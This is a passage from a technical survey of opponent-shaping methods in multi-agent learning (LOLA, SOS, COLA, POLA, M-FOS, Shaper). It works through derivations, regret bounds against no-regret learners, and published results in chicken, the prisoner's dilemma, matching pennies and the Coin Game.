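Suppose p and q both start at one half. The shaper's ordinary gradient is 1 − 100q = −49, which pushes it towards swerving. Its payoff changes with q at a rate of −1 − 100p = −51, because it loses heavily when the learner goes straight. The learner's gradient changes with p at a rate of −100, because going straight becomes worse for the learner as p rises. LOLA's correction is the product of these two rates and the look-ahead rate η, or 5,100η. If η is above about 0.01, the correction outweighs the ordinary gradient and turns the shaper towards going straight.

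The naive learner also starts with a gradient of −49 and has no correction, so it learns to swerve. Once its chance of going straight drops below 1%, the shaper's ordinary gradient also turns positive, and the pair settles at the equilibrium the shaper prefers.

If the parameters are log-odds, the threshold for η rises to about 0.15. Lu and colleagues used a learning rate of 1. They list no discount factor for chicken, which suggests that each episode was a single round. If the look-ahead rate was also 1, then by the formula the first update adds about 67 to the shaper's log-odds, making it practically certain to go straight. That fits their observation that LOLA goes straight with high probability after one update against most random policies.

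The table gives Lu and colleagues' results. M-MAML is a comparison method that learns only a good opening policy and then follows the naive gradient.

| First player | Second player | First player's score | Second player's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LOLA | Naive learner | 0.94 | −0.97 |
| M-FOS | Naive learner | 0.97 | −1.03 |
| M-MAML | Naive learner | 0.27 | −0.27 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −85.96 | −85.96 |
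| M-FOS | M-FOS | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| M-MAML | M-MAML | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| M-FOS | LOLA | −0.94 | 0.87 |
| M-FOS, learned opening | LOLA | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| M-FOS | M-MAML | 0.86 | −1.08 |
| LOLA | M-MAML | 0.40 | −0.42 |

LOLA came within 0.06 of the highest possible payoff against the naive learner. The learner's payoff fell almost a point below 0, the baseline without a shaper, so this result counts as extraction. M-FOS did only slightly better than LOLA because there was almost nothing left to gain.

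When both players are LOLA agents, the same behaviour makes each act as if the other will give way, and their score of −85.96 means that they crashed in about 86% of rounds. The log-odds help to explain why they don't recover, since even a huge loss produces only a tiny gradient when both players are almost certain to go straight.

M-FOS's two results against LOLA show how much the timing of a commitment matters. M-FOS normally starts each trial with a random policy, which gives LOLA time to commit to going straight in its first update. M-FOS then has to swerve, and it scores −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87 despite looking much further ahead. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS learn its opening policy too, M-FOS scored 0.5 and LOLA scored −1.5, which is worse than the −1 LOLA could have guaranteed itself. Those two scores imply a crash in about one round in 200.

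A naive learner never competes to commit first, so a shaper may not need to shape after the opening. *Meta-Value Learning* (2023) reports 0.98 for M-MAML, far above Lu and colleagues' 0.27, and −0.99 for its naive opponent. An extreme opening policy is enough because the naive gradient hardly changes a policy whose log-odds are very large, and the learner swerves in the meantime.

LOLA's results in *Meta-Value Learning* are much milder. It scored 0.38 against the naive learner's −0.40, and two LOLA agents averaged −1.64. Different payoffs are unlikely to explain this, because the M-FOS scores against a naive learner match Lu and colleagues'. A smaller look-ahead rate could explain the difference. When the rate is below the threshold, LOLA starts out swerving like other agents, and the winner depends more on the starting policies. LOLA's near-total win in chicken therefore seems to depend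 on its settings.

### The criticisms of LOLA, and its repairs

Most criticism of LOLA concerns its assumption that the other player is naive, which is false when two LOLA agents play each other. The assumption holds against a naive learner, so fixes designed for pairs of shapers can leave the lopsided outcomes unchanged, or even reduce the shaper's advantage.

In *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018) pointed out a mistake in LOLA that does apply against a naive learner. LOLA treats the learner's next step as a response to the shaper's new policy, although the learner can't respond to that policy until the step after. They also restored a term that the original derivation had dropped, (∂²V₁/∂θ₁∂θ₂) · Δθ₂, which adjusts the shaper's gradient for the learner's anticipated step without trying to influence that step. An update with this term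 but no shaping term is an older method called LookAhead, and LookAhead agents mostly defect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

In the two-probability model, the restored term leads the shaper to take more for itself. A learner moving toward more cooperation will collect more rewards, so a high a appears to reduce the shaper's payoff more. The shaper still loses full cooperation at rates below 1/3, but it now takes an unequal share at every rate between 1/3 and 1, instead of only up to 1/2.

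Letcher and colleagues call LOLA "arrogant" because it can push a pair of agents away from a good resting point. Their example is the tandem game, in which two players choose numbers x and y and suffer losses of (x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y. Naive learners settle where x + y = 1, with an average loss of zero. Two LOLA agents each raise their own number because their look-ahead predicts that the other will lower its number in response, and they end with an average loss of 4/9.

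A naive learner does compensate when a LOLA agent raises x. Working through the updates for one LOLA agent and one naive learner, with both rates at 0.1, shows that x + y settles at 1.125. After that, the LOLA agent's x rises by 0.025 per update and the naive learner's y falls by the same amount. The LOLA agent's loss drops by 0.05 per update and the naive learner's grows by 0.05, without limit. The arrogance that hurts two LOLA agents when they play each other therefore benefits a LOLA agent facing a naive learner.

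Letcher and colleagues' remedy, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), gives the shaping term a weight between 0 and 1. SOS reduces the weight when shaping would reverse the direction of the LookAhead update, or when both players' gradients are small. They proved that SOS converges to stable resting points if it starts nearby and takes small enough steps. They tested pairs of SOS agents in the tandem game and the prisoner's dilemma, and in the dilemma these pairs did as well as LOLA. When one SOS agent plays a naive learner in the tandem game, both come to rest near x + y = 1, because SOS turns the shaping off before the shaper can move the learner any further.

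Willi and colleagues found that pairs of SOS agents crash in chicken, as do pairs using the LOLA formula above. The restored term explains the SOS crashes. When both players go straight with probability one half, it equals −100 × (−49η), or 4,900η, which pushes the shaper toward going straight. This push comes from predicting that the learner will move toward swerving, so reducing the weight on the shaping term doesn't remove it.

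Willi and colleagues tried to correct LOLA's assumption that its opponent is a naive learner. Their method, COLA, trains neural networks to produce a pair of updates, each the right response to the other. COLA agents swerved in chicken, but Willi and colleagues also proved that even mutually consistent updates can push players away from stable resting points, so LOLA's arrogance has another source. When the opponent is a naive learner, LOLA's assumption is correct, and COLA replaces it with the false assumption that the opponent is also a shaper.

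An experiment by Foerster and colleagues suggests how much a shaper could lose by modeling its opponent incorrectly. They paired a second-order LOLA agent with a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma. The second-order agent assumes that the other player uses ordinary LOLA. Both players scored −1.46. When ordinary LOLA played the naive learner, it scored −1.28 and the learner scored −1.54, so the more elaborate model of the opponent eliminated the shaper's lead.

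Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, found that LOLA's outcome depends on how policies are parameterized. When they applied an invertible transformation to the five policy parameters, which kept every policy available, LOLA no longer found tit-for-tat. With neural network policies, it often ended in defection when the rewards for cooperating were low. Their fix, POLA, searches for a policy that scores well after the other player's predicted response, while penalizing large changes in its own behaviour. The penalty depends on move probabilities, so two parameterizations of the same policy lead to the same update.

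Zhao and colleagues' practical version of POLA for small games, outer POLA, still predicts the other player's response as one gradient step, which is correct for a naive learner. It found tit-for-tat with both ordinary and neural-network policies. They tested POLA agents against each other and against players that always defect. The results show more reliable reciprocity but don't establish how POLA would divide the gains with a naive learner.

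Levi and colleagues tested their repair, WelFuSe, against naive learners. WelFuSe runs LOLA with a choice of three goals: the shaper's own score, the lower of the two players' scores, or the smallest gap between them. Over repeated episodes, it learns which goal brings the shaper the highest score. They tried it in the game of chicken with exact LOLA, which calculates the shaper's score after the predicted step directly instead of approximating it. At a look-ahead rate of 25, two exact LOLA agents crashed, though Willi and colleagues had seen exact LOLA swerve at a much lower look-ahead rate. Two WelFuSe agents dropped the selfish goal and reached an equal outcome without crashing. Against a naive learner, WelFuSe quickly rejected the two fairer goals and earned the same optimal score as exact LOLA, because selfishness never lowers the shaper's score when the learner always gives way.

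## Steering a learner across many updates

LOLA looks one learner update ahead. M-FOS and a later method, Shaper, plan over a whole trial, which spans many updates, so they can spend several episodes making a learner more cooperative and benefit from that cooperation afterwards. They can also change their own policy before the learner has finished adjusting to the previous one. In the prisoner's dilemma, they hold a naive learner's average payoff below −2, the amount it could guarantee itself by always defecting.

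### Each episode as one move

Lu and colleagues treat a trial as a game in its own right, the meta-game, in which each episode counts as a single move. In the prisoner's dilemma, one trial of M-FOS works like this:

1. Both players start with random policies of five probabilities.
2. They play an episode, and the program calculates both scores exactly from the two policies.
3. The learner takes one gradient step, computed against the policy the shaper has just used.
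4. A neural network, the outer policy, reads both players' policies from that episode and produces five new probabilities for the shaper.
5. The players repeat steps 2 to 4 until the trial has lasted 100 episodes.
6. The training algorithm adds up the shaper's scores over the trial, with a slight discount for later episodes, and adjusts the outer policy to make high totals more likely. The next trial starts with a new random learner.

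A naive learner's next policy depends only on the two current policies, so the outer policy has all the information it needs to predict what the learner will do. M-FOS does not need a formula for the learner's update or derivatives through it, because it learns by trial and error how learners respond. In these small games, however, it observes the learner's five probabilities directly, which an opponent could normally keep private.

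### Two networks or one

When policies are neural networks, an outer policy can't easily take one as input and output another. Lu and colleagues' larger version of M-FOS has two recurrent networks, which carry a memory called a hidden state from one step to the next. The inner network plays the game and loses its memory at the end of each episode. The outer network processes a record of the finished episode and gives the inner network a short list of numbers, which stays the same throughout the next episode.

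Khan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of memory in this design. History covers earlier rounds of the current episode, and a player needs it to reward or punish recent moves. Context covers earlier episodes of the trial, which show how the learner is changing. Their method, Shaper, handles both with a single recurrent network that keeps its hidden state between episodes and resets it only when the trial ends. In the matrix games, Shaper has 1,104 adjustable parameters and M-FOS has 5,360. The Good Shepherd method has 416, and its memory covers only the previous round.

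The Shaper network's weights stay fixed during a trial, so it adapts to the learner only through its hidden state. Khan and colleagues trained the weights with evolution strategies, the altered-copies method that Balaguer and colleagues also used. Shaper's training ran for 5,000 generations, with 1,000 copies in each.

The learner computes each update from many games running in parallel, but each hidden state follows only one of them. Khan and colleagues averaged the hidden states across the games to fill in the missing information. This sped up M-FOS's training in the prisoner's dilemma but made no significant difference in their other matrix-game tests, including those with Shaper.

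### Scores in the prisoner's dilemma

M-FOS scored −0.51 and the naive learner −2.14 when M-FOS was trained with the better of two algorithms. With the other algorithm, the learner scored −1.69. Lu and colleagues' plots of one trial show how M-FOS came out ahead. It first played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating often. It then switched repeatedly between an extortion-like policy, which gave the learner some reason to cooperate, and a defecting policy, which took advantage of that cooperation.

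Looking one step ahead offered little protection against this. When M-FOS trained against LOLA, it scored −0.73 and LOLA scored −2.09.

Khan and colleagues ran a harder version of the experiment, with a PPO learner, 100 rounds per episode and 100 episodes per trial. The table gives their results alongside Lu and colleagues'. The cooperation rates are estimated from the scores and are less precise for the finite game, where the scores have only one decimal place.

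| Shaper and game | Shaper's score | Learner's score | Shaper cooperates | Learner cooperates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M-FOS, discounted game | −0.51 | −2.14 | 40% | 95% |
| Shaper, finite game | −0.1 | −2.8 | 10% | 100% |
| M-FOS, finite game | −0.6 | −2.3 | 27% | 83% |
| Good Shepherd, finite game | −1.0 | −1.3 | 80% | 90% |

The first three rows show extraction, and the last shows unequal gain. Shaper's result is the most extreme. The learners facing it cooperated in nearly every round, while Shaper cooperated in about one in ten. Their average payoff was close to −3, the worst in the game, and scores varied little across 20 random learners.

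M-FOS scored −0.51, almost equal to the fixed-policy ceiling of −0.5, even though its average includes the opening episodes, when the learner was still close to its random starting policy. Shaper scored −0.1, well above the ceiling. Khan and colleagues call the shapers' policies extortion-like, but no fixed extortionate policy could have scored −0.1 against a fully adapted learner.

A learner that averages less than −2 is not at an equilibrium, since always defecting would have earned it at least −2. Its updates move it towards better replies, but the shaper may already have dropped the policy that each update responds to.

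### How a learner falls below −2

The illustrative two-probability model shows where the loss comes from. As before, the shaper cooperates with probability a after the learner cooperates and b after it defects, and the learner cooperates in a share q of rounds. Write s for the slope of the learner's payoff in q:

s = 2(a − b) − 1

The learner's payoff in an episode is −2 + 2b + sq. After the episode, it takes a gradient step of size α:

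new q = q + αs

Squaring both sides gives

(new q)² = q² + 2αsq + α²s²

and solving for sq gives

sq = ((new q)² − q²)/(2α) − (α/2)s²

Now average over a trial of T updates. Every q² except the first and last cancels, which leaves

learner's mean payoff = −2 + 2 mean(b) + (final q² − initial q²)/(2αT) − (α/2) mean(s²)

This holds exactly as long as no step would take q below 0 or above 1.

The first two terms add up to what the learner would have earned by always defecting, which is −2 if the shaper never forgives a defection (b = 0). Either of the last two terms can reduce the learner's payoff below that amount.

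The third term is negative when the learner ends the trial less cooperative than it started. Suppose the learner starts at q = 0.8 with a slow learning rate of α = 0.004, while the shaper defects in every round. After 100 updates, q has fallen to 0.4, and the learner has averaged −2.60 and the shaper −0.80. The shaper's advantage comes only from the learner's initial cooperation, which runs out, so the same policy over 1,000 updates would give the learner an average of −2.08 and the shaper only −1.84.

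If the learner takes very small steps and ends where it started, the third and fourth terms vanish. The learner then averages −2 when b is 0, however often the shaper teaches cooperation and exploits it, because the learner's gains while q rises offset its losses while q falls.

Large steps upset this balance, and the fourth term measures the resulting loss. Suppose α = 0.4 and the learner starts at q = 0.6. The shaper plays tit-for-tat for one episode, which makes the slope 1. The learner earns −1.4 and moves to full cooperation. In the next episode the shaper always defects, so the learner earns −3 and drops back to q = 0.6. Its average over the two episodes is −2.2, which is 0.2 below its guaranteed payoff, as the formula predicts. The learner overshoots because it takes a large step in response to tit-for-tat, then plays a whole episode against defection before it can update again.

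In this example the shaper averages −0.7, which is no better than a good fixed policy could score, even though the learner loses. No step size lets the shaper average more than −0.5 in the long run in this model, because it has to rebuild the learner's cooperation after each round of exploitation and scores lower while that cooperation is low.

That limit disappears if the learner stores q as log-odds, as Lu and colleagues' learners do with their probabilities. Suppose the learner starts at even odds with a step size of 16. One episode of tit-for-tat raises q from 0.5 to 0.98. The gradient on log-odds contains the factor q(1 − q), which is now tiny, so the learner reacts very slowly when the shaper starts defecting. Over five episodes of defection, q falls to 0.976, 0.966, 0.944, 0.878 and finally 0.56. Across all six episodes, the shaper averages −0.33 and the learner −2.71. The learner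 finishes slightly more cooperative than it began, so the shaper can repeat the cycle.

A similar effect may explain Shaper's −0.1 and −2.8. Khan and colleagues set their learner's learning rate to 1, and its optimiser, Adam, rescales gradients so that even small ones can produce large steps. A few episodes of reward could then have made the learner cooperate almost all the time. Their results don't show how much of the learner's loss came from this. PPO's sampling and limits on each update also make it hard to compare the results directly with the model.

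### What memory adds

Matching pennies is zero-sum, so a shaper can only win by anticipating the learner. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, M-FOS averaged 0.20 per round against a naive learner. In Khan and colleagues' finite version of the game, Shaper averaged 0.9, M-FOS 0.8 and the Good Shepherd 0.0.

The fixed policy fails because the learner adapts to it. Suppose that in the one-shot game, where the shaper wins when the coins match, the learner chooses heads with probability 0.7. The shaper plays heads and wins 0.4 per round on average. With a step size of 0.2, the learner then lowers its probability of heads to 0.3. If the shaper switches to tails, it again wins an average of 0.4 per round, and the learner moves back to 0.7. A shaper that keeps playing heads loses an average of 0.4 per round in the second episode and 1 per round from then on.

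To keep winning, the shaper has to track which action the learner is currently more likely to play. M-FOS gets this from the learner's policy, and Shaper infers it from earlier rounds. The winnings in the example are also proportional to the learner's step size, because larger steps move it further past even odds. Step size could partly explain the gap between 0.20 and 0.9. Lu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 in matching pennies, while Khan and colleagues list a rate of 1 for their learner in the prisoner's dilemma but don't give a separate one for matching pennies.

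Khan and colleagues tested the role of memory by resetting Shaper's hidden state after every episode. With two rounds per episode, Shaper scored 0.5 without the resets and 0.0 with them. With 100 rounds per episode, it scored 0.5 either way. In a long episode, Shaper can infer the learner's current policy from the opening rounds and still have plenty of time to exploit it. Remembering earlier episodes helps when the current one is too short to reveal that policy.

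In another test, using the prisoner's dilemma, the learner stopped updating after two episodes, which had never happened during Shaper's training. With no learning left to influence, the shaper's best option was to find the best reply to the learner's final policy. Shaper scored −0.8 and the learner −2.0, compared with −1.25 and −1.75 when the hidden state was reset between episodes. The Good Shepherd kept using its usual policy even though it no longer served a purpose.

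These scores imply that Shaper cooperated in about 40% of rounds with or without the resets, but the learner cooperated in 80% of rounds against the complete network and only 58% against the one with resets. Memory seems to have helped Shaper choose when to cooperate, depending on the learner it faced. Khan and colleagues' plots support this, as they show the complete network moving to constant defection against learners that had settled into unconditional cooperation or defection.

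### Which learners can resist

The experiments cover a few learners with particular settings. Theorists have separately studied how much a player who knows the other's learning rule can gain in general. Their central concept is regret, the difference between what the learner earned and what the best single action would have earned against the same opponent moves. A no-regret learner's average regret shrinks towards zero as the game goes on.

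In the two-probability model, the combined loss from falling cooperation and overshooting equals the learner's regret relative to always defecting. If b is 0 and the step size is 1/√T, this loss is at most 1/√T per round, which is 0.1 for 100 updates and 0.01 for 10,000. The learner that scored −2.8 against Shaper had an average regret of at least 0.8. Much of the extraction in these experiments may therefore depend on large learner steps and short trials.

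Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, compared a planner's score with its Stackelberg value, the most it could earn as a leader committed to one mixed strategy. They showed that a planner can get arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner, as long as none of the learner's actions is redundant. They also identified three conditions under which it can't do better by a lasting amount per round:

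- The game is constant-sum, so that one player's gain is always the other's loss.
- The learner has only two actions.
- The learner has low swap regret, a stricter standard explained below.

The first condition covers matching pennies. Against a no-regret learner, winnings like 0.20 or 0.9 per round would shrink as the game got longer. The second covers the two-probability model, where the learner is in effect choosing between always cooperating and always defecting. A learner with five probabilities has many more strategies available, so the two-action result doesn't apply to it.

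With three actions, a planner can sometimes earn much more than the Stackelberg value. Deng and colleagues proved this with the following game, where ε is a very small positive number and each cell lists the planner's payoff first.

| Planner | Left | Middle | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 0, ε | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The planner wants the learner to choose Right while the planner plays Bottom. But if the planner commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle, and the planner loses 2. If the planner plays Bottom half the time or less, no column gives it more than 0 on average. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

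Now suppose the learner is mean-based, meaning it almost never plays an action whose total payoff so far is well behind another's. Many standard algorithms are of this type, including multiplicative weights, which raises the probability of actions with high past payoffs. The planner plays Top for the first half of the game. Left builds a tiny lead, and Middle falls far behind because it would have lost 1 every round. The planner then switches to Bottom. Left soon loses its lead, but Middle needs the whole second half to make up its deficit, so the learner spends nearly all of that time on Right. The planner gets about 2 per round in the second half and averages 1 overall.

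The learner has almost no ordinary regret, since no single action would have done better over the whole game. The mistake shows up in its swap regret, which measures how much it could have gained by replacing one action with another in every round where it played the first. Here, replacing Right with Middle would have earned the learner an extra 1 in nearly every round of the second half.

Gradient learners adapt faster than this, but a planner can exploit them too. *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) gives an example in which both players choose a number from 1 to 3. The planner gets 1 if the numbers match and 0 otherwise. The learner gets 1 for choosing the number after the planner's (with 1 coming after 3), 0 for a match and 1/2 for the remaining number. A planner that commits to a fixed strategy can earn at most 1/3 per round.

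Suppose the learner is choosing 1. The planner also plays 1, and the learner's gradient moves it to 2. During the move, the probability of a match falls steadily from 1 to 0, so the planner earns 1/2 on average. Once the learner reaches 2, the planner switches to 2, and the cycle continues through 3 and back to 1. In a simulation of 100,000 rounds, each move took 633 rounds and the planner averaged 0.498.

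Unlike the gain from overshoot in the dilemma model, this gain doesn't disappear when the learner takes smaller steps. In that model, the learner's state is a single number, so it has to return the way it came, and on the way back up it regains what it lost. A learner with three actions can travel in a loop, and the planner can profit on every part of it. The gradient learner in this example even has low ordinary regret over every stretch of the game. A naive learner with five probabilities can also move in loops, but these proofs don't establish whether a shaper can profit from that in the prisoner's dilemma.

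In general games, low swap regret determines whether a learner is guaranteed to limit a planner to roughly the Stackelberg value. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) completed Deng and colleagues' result by proving that every learner without low swap regret has some game in which a planner can beat that value by a lasting amount. The proof builds a different game for each learner, sometimes with a very large number of planner actions, so a learner without low swap regret may still be safe in a particular game.

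A learner also has to randomise. In *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026), Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos point out that a planner can win every round of matching pennies against a deterministic learner by simulating it and predicting each move. Naive learners do randomise, but large updates can push their probabilities close to 0 or 1 and make them nearly as predictable. Shaper's 0.9 is close to the maximum of 1.

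The same work describes a learner that resists manipulation even when both players have budgets to spend over the whole game. With budgets, no learner can guarantee low regret against every opponent, so this one instead forecasts the other player's behaviour and plays a best reply to the forecast. It keeps the forecasts accurate on average for each reply it might choose. A planner can then exceed the budgeted version of the Stackelberg value by at most order √T in total.

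### How the gains grow with time

Even when a planner can't sustain a gain per round, its total gain may still grow. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) describes two sources of such gains in zero-sum games, both measured as the total above what the planner could guarantee itself against any opponent.

Passive surplus comes from playing one safe strategy while the learner gradually abandons its bad actions. It is proportional to 1/η, where η is the learner's step size, because a slower learner makes the same mistakes for longer. Active surplus comes from changing strategy and exploiting the learner's delayed response, and its total over T rounds is proportional to ηT. These surpluses closely resemble the two losses in the dilemma model, where the total loss from using up initial cooperation is at most 1/(2α) and the total loss from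 overshooting grows with αT.

A learner can't make both passive and active surplus small by adjusting its step size. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) found that with a step size of order T^(−β), passive surplus grows like T^β and active surplus like T^(1−β). At β = 1/2, both grow like √T, so the gain per round shrinks like 1/√T. Passive surplus is zero in games like rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies, where every reply to the safe strategy is equally good. In matching pennies, a planner facing a learner that starts at even odds therefore has to keep changing its play to gain any surplus.

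A planner can still gain by alternating between strategies when noise distorts the payoffs a learner sees and the learner takes smaller steps over time. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) finds that, under certain conditions on the noise, the total gain is of order √T when the step size falls in proportion to 1/√t.

### The difficulty of finding the best plan

Profitable plans exist, but finding the best one can be extremely hard. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always come within a small fixed loss per round of the best plan against a mean-based learner in general-sum games. This holds even if the planner knows the learner's rule exactly and can randomise its moves. Zero-sum games are much easier, because a planner that plays the best reply to the learner's current probabilities in every round comes within the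 learner's total regret of the best plan.

*Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes mean-based learners against which a planner needs exponentially many rounds to get near its Stackelberg value. Deng and colleagues' guarantee still holds for these learners, but only over extremely long games.

These results concern the hardest games in large families, so they don't rule out good plans in a game as small as the prisoner's dilemma. But they suggest that we shouldn't expect a method like M-FOS to find the best plan in every game.

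In *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping*, Fung, Wan and colleagues (2024) examined how much experience M-FOS might need. They replaced its continuous policies with a finite grid and its neural network with a table. The resulting method, R-FOS, treats each choice as if it had the highest possible value until it has tried that choice often enough. They proved that R-FOS will very probably find a policy close to the best one, apart from an error caused by the grid. The experience required for their guarantee grows exponentially with the number of states, actions and agents in the underlying game.

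If each of the five probabilities in a memory-one policy can take ten values, a player has 100,000 possible policies, and two players have 10 billion possible pairs of policies. A policy that remembers two rounds needs 21 probabilities, which gives each player 10²¹ possible policies.

Fung and colleagues' experiments in matching pennies also showed exponential growth. Their learner used Q-learning, which updates a table of estimated action values, so the results don't apply directly to gradient learners. The guarantee gives an amount of experience that is enough for R-FOS, but M-FOS may need far less because its neural network can apply what it learns from one policy to similar ones.

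## The Coin Game and other grid worlds

In a matrix game, an untrained agent can cooperate or defect in the first round because each choice is a single move. In the Coin Game, a player cooperates by walking past the other player's coins to reach its own, and an untrained agent first has to learn to walk to coins at all. If a shaper outscores a learner there, it may have changed which coins the learner goes for, or it may simply reach coins faster. The main difficulty with the grid-world results is telling these two explanations apart.

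### Speed and colour

In the matrix games, M-FOS read the learner's policy directly. Here both players are neural networks, so the shaper has to infer from the play how the learner is changing.

A score in the Coin Game mixes how many coins each player takes with whose coins they are:

shaper's score = coins the shaper takes − 2 × shaper's coins that the learner takes

learner's score = coins the learner takes − 2 × learner's coins that the shaper takes

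Adding the two lines gives the number of coins that players took in their own colour minus the number they took in the other's.

In the version Khan and colleagues used, the board always holds one coin of each colour. It has nine squares and its edges wrap around, so a new coin is at most two moves away. By a rough calculation, a player that always walks straight to its own coin takes one every 1.4 steps, or about ten in a 16-step episode. Two perfect cooperators would therefore score about 10 each. None of the pairs below comes close to that, so the quicker player could gain a lot by collecting more coins of either colour.

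Zhao and colleagues used a version with one coin on the board at a time, where the best average is 1/3 of a point per step, or about 5 points per episode. Scores from different versions are not directly comparable.

### M-FOS against a PPO learner

In 2022, Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS against a PPO learner in trials of 16 episodes with 16 steps each. Over a whole trial, M-FOS scored 44.26 and the learner scored −24.62, while two PPO learners playing each other scored 4.25 each. Per episode, that is about 2.8 for M-FOS, −1.5 for its learner and 0.3 for each player in the naive pair. This was extraction, because the learner facing M-FOS scored less than a PPO learner did against another PPO learner.

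The combined score rose from 8.50 for two naive learners to 19.64, which means players took their own colour more often relative to the other's. Lu and colleagues' plot also shows the learner choosing its own colour more often as the trial went on. Both results are consistent with shaping, but the plot shows the share of coins rather than the number, so a learner that took very few coins could produce the same curve.

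The size of M-FOS's lead has varied a lot between studies. When Khan and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning, it scored only 0.94 per episode and the learner scored −0.23. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* reports a 2026 rerun of the original code in which M-FOS scored 70.89 per trial and the learner −75.00, or about 4.4 and −4.7 per episode, although only two of the three runs met the target set in advance. Their combined score was slightly negative, so the pair took the wrong colour a little more often than the right one. Across the two studies, the learner finished between half a point and about five points per episode below the baseline.

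### The retest over 100 seeds

Khan and colleagues evaluated several trained shapers against new PPO learners, using 100 random seeds. The table gives scores per episode. The last two rows are controls without a shaper.

| First player | Mean score | Learner's mean | Median score | Learner's median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good Shepherd | 5.44 | −4.17 | 4.48 | −2.63 |
| Shaper | 4.63 | −3.35 | 3.46 | −1.73 |
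| M-FOS, evolution strategies | 3.13 | 2.27 | 3.19 | 3.28 |
| M-FOS, reinforcement learning | 0.94 | −0.23 | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| Pre-trained naive agent | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.07 | 1.48 |
| Second naive learner | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.09 |

The Good Shepherd, which keeps one fixed policy, and Shaper, which carries a memory from episode to episode, both gained payoff at the learner's expense. When M-FOS was trained by evolution strategies, however, both it and the learner finished far above the baseline, with M-FOS ahead on the means and the learner very slightly ahead on the medians. Lu and colleagues' M-FOS, trained with PPO, had exploited its learner, so how a shaper is trained may matter as much as its design.

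The medians for Shaper and the Good Shepherd are less lopsided than the means, which suggests that a minority of very lopsided runs raised the means. Khan and colleagues report a standard deviation of only 0.66 for Shaper's score, yet its median is 1.17 below its mean. A median cannot be more than one standard deviation from the mean, so if both figures describe the same runs, the standard deviation must be larger than reported.

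Learners stayed far below the baseline even when Khan and colleagues extended the trials to 5,000 episodes. Shaper averaged 5.21 and its learner −4.84. The Good Shepherd averaged 5.38, and its learner improved slightly, from −4.17 to −3.31. The learner has no safe policy in this game, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, so a quick opponent may be able to keep its score below 0 permanently.

### Learners that never learn

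Khan and colleagues raised two objections to the Coin Game as a test of shaping. The first is that, late in its training, a shaper has played the game many times, while each new learner starts with a random network. They found that a practised agent could take the coins before the beginner reached them, so the beginner got too little reward for walking towards coins to learn to do it.

A blocked learner and a shaped one can produce identical scores. Shaper averaged 4.63 and the learner −3.35. These scores would result if the learner took no coins while Shaper took about 3.0 of its own colour and 1.7 of the learner's. They would also result if the learner took 3.6 coins, all of its own colour, while Shaper took 4.6, three quarters of them in the learner's colour. Only in the second case has the learner acquired a preference for its own colour that Shaper can exploit. An experimenter has to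 count the coins each agent takes to tell the two cases apart.

Khan and colleagues dealt with the problem in two ways. They changed each player's view of the grid so that the player always appears at the centre. With this egocentric view, a new learner came to collect roughly as many coins as a competent opponent, either a trained PPO agent or one of two scripted coin-chasers. They also added a control in which they trained two naive learners together, froze one, and trained a new learner against it. The frozen agent has the same kind of head start as a shaper, but its training never rewarded it for influencing what another agent learns.

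The frozen agent led the new learner by an average of only 1.0 point per episode, compared with 8.0 for Shaper and 9.6 for the Good Shepherd, so ordinary practice can't explain most of the gap. The shapers could still have gained their lead by deliberately keeping beginners from learning, because their training rewards anything that raises their total against beginners, whereas the frozen agent trained alongside an equally experienced partner. Khan and colleagues provide better evidence against such blocking. They counted the coins and judged from the results that Shaper's learner had become competent.

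A tournament in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* provides another, unintended control. The paper introduces DUOS, a method that learns a rule for updating its own policy after each episode. In the Coin Game, this rule can only multiply an ordinary policy-gradient step by a factor between −1 and 1, which can vary by situation. After training, every factor was between 0.99 and 1.00, so DUOS was in effect a naive learner. It also started each trial with a new random network.

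*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) introduced the Reciprocator, another of the entrants. It earns an extra internal reward for helping a player that has helped it and for harming one that has harmed it. The table shows the entrants' results converted to points per episode, averaged over trials of 16 episodes against the same kind of PPO learner.

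| First player | First player's score | PPO learner's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shaper | 8.0 | −11.3 |
| M-FOS | 6.2 | −6.7 |
| DUOS | 3.5 | −3.2 |
| Reciprocator | −4.1 | 3.9 |

Two of these PPO learners score close to 0 when they play each other. DUOS pushed its opponent well below that with no head start and no shaping. It probably did so by learning faster, since its learning rate was ten times higher, though PPO makes 80 passes over each batch, which makes the rates hard to compare. DUOS's lead was about half of M-FOS's and a third of Shaper's. So a lead of several points over a trial as short as 16 episodes is not by itself evidence of shaping.

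The Reciprocator's loss isn't good evidence against its method either. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the agent's influence appeared only after about 25 episodes, and these trials had ended by then.

### Why memory made no difference

Khan and colleagues based their second objection on the Good Shepherd's success. The Good Shepherd's policy network has no memory, so in principle it can't punish a learner for an earlier theft. Yet in the Coin Game it scored slightly higher than Shaper, with 688 parameters to Shaper's 2,272.

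The positions on the board often show what has just happened. If both players and a coin are on the same square, either all three started the episode there, which has a 0.12% chance according to Khan and colleagues, or both players went for the same coin and its replacement appeared on their square. In the second case, one player was going for the other's colour. A policy that responds to the current position can therefore punish defection without remembering it.

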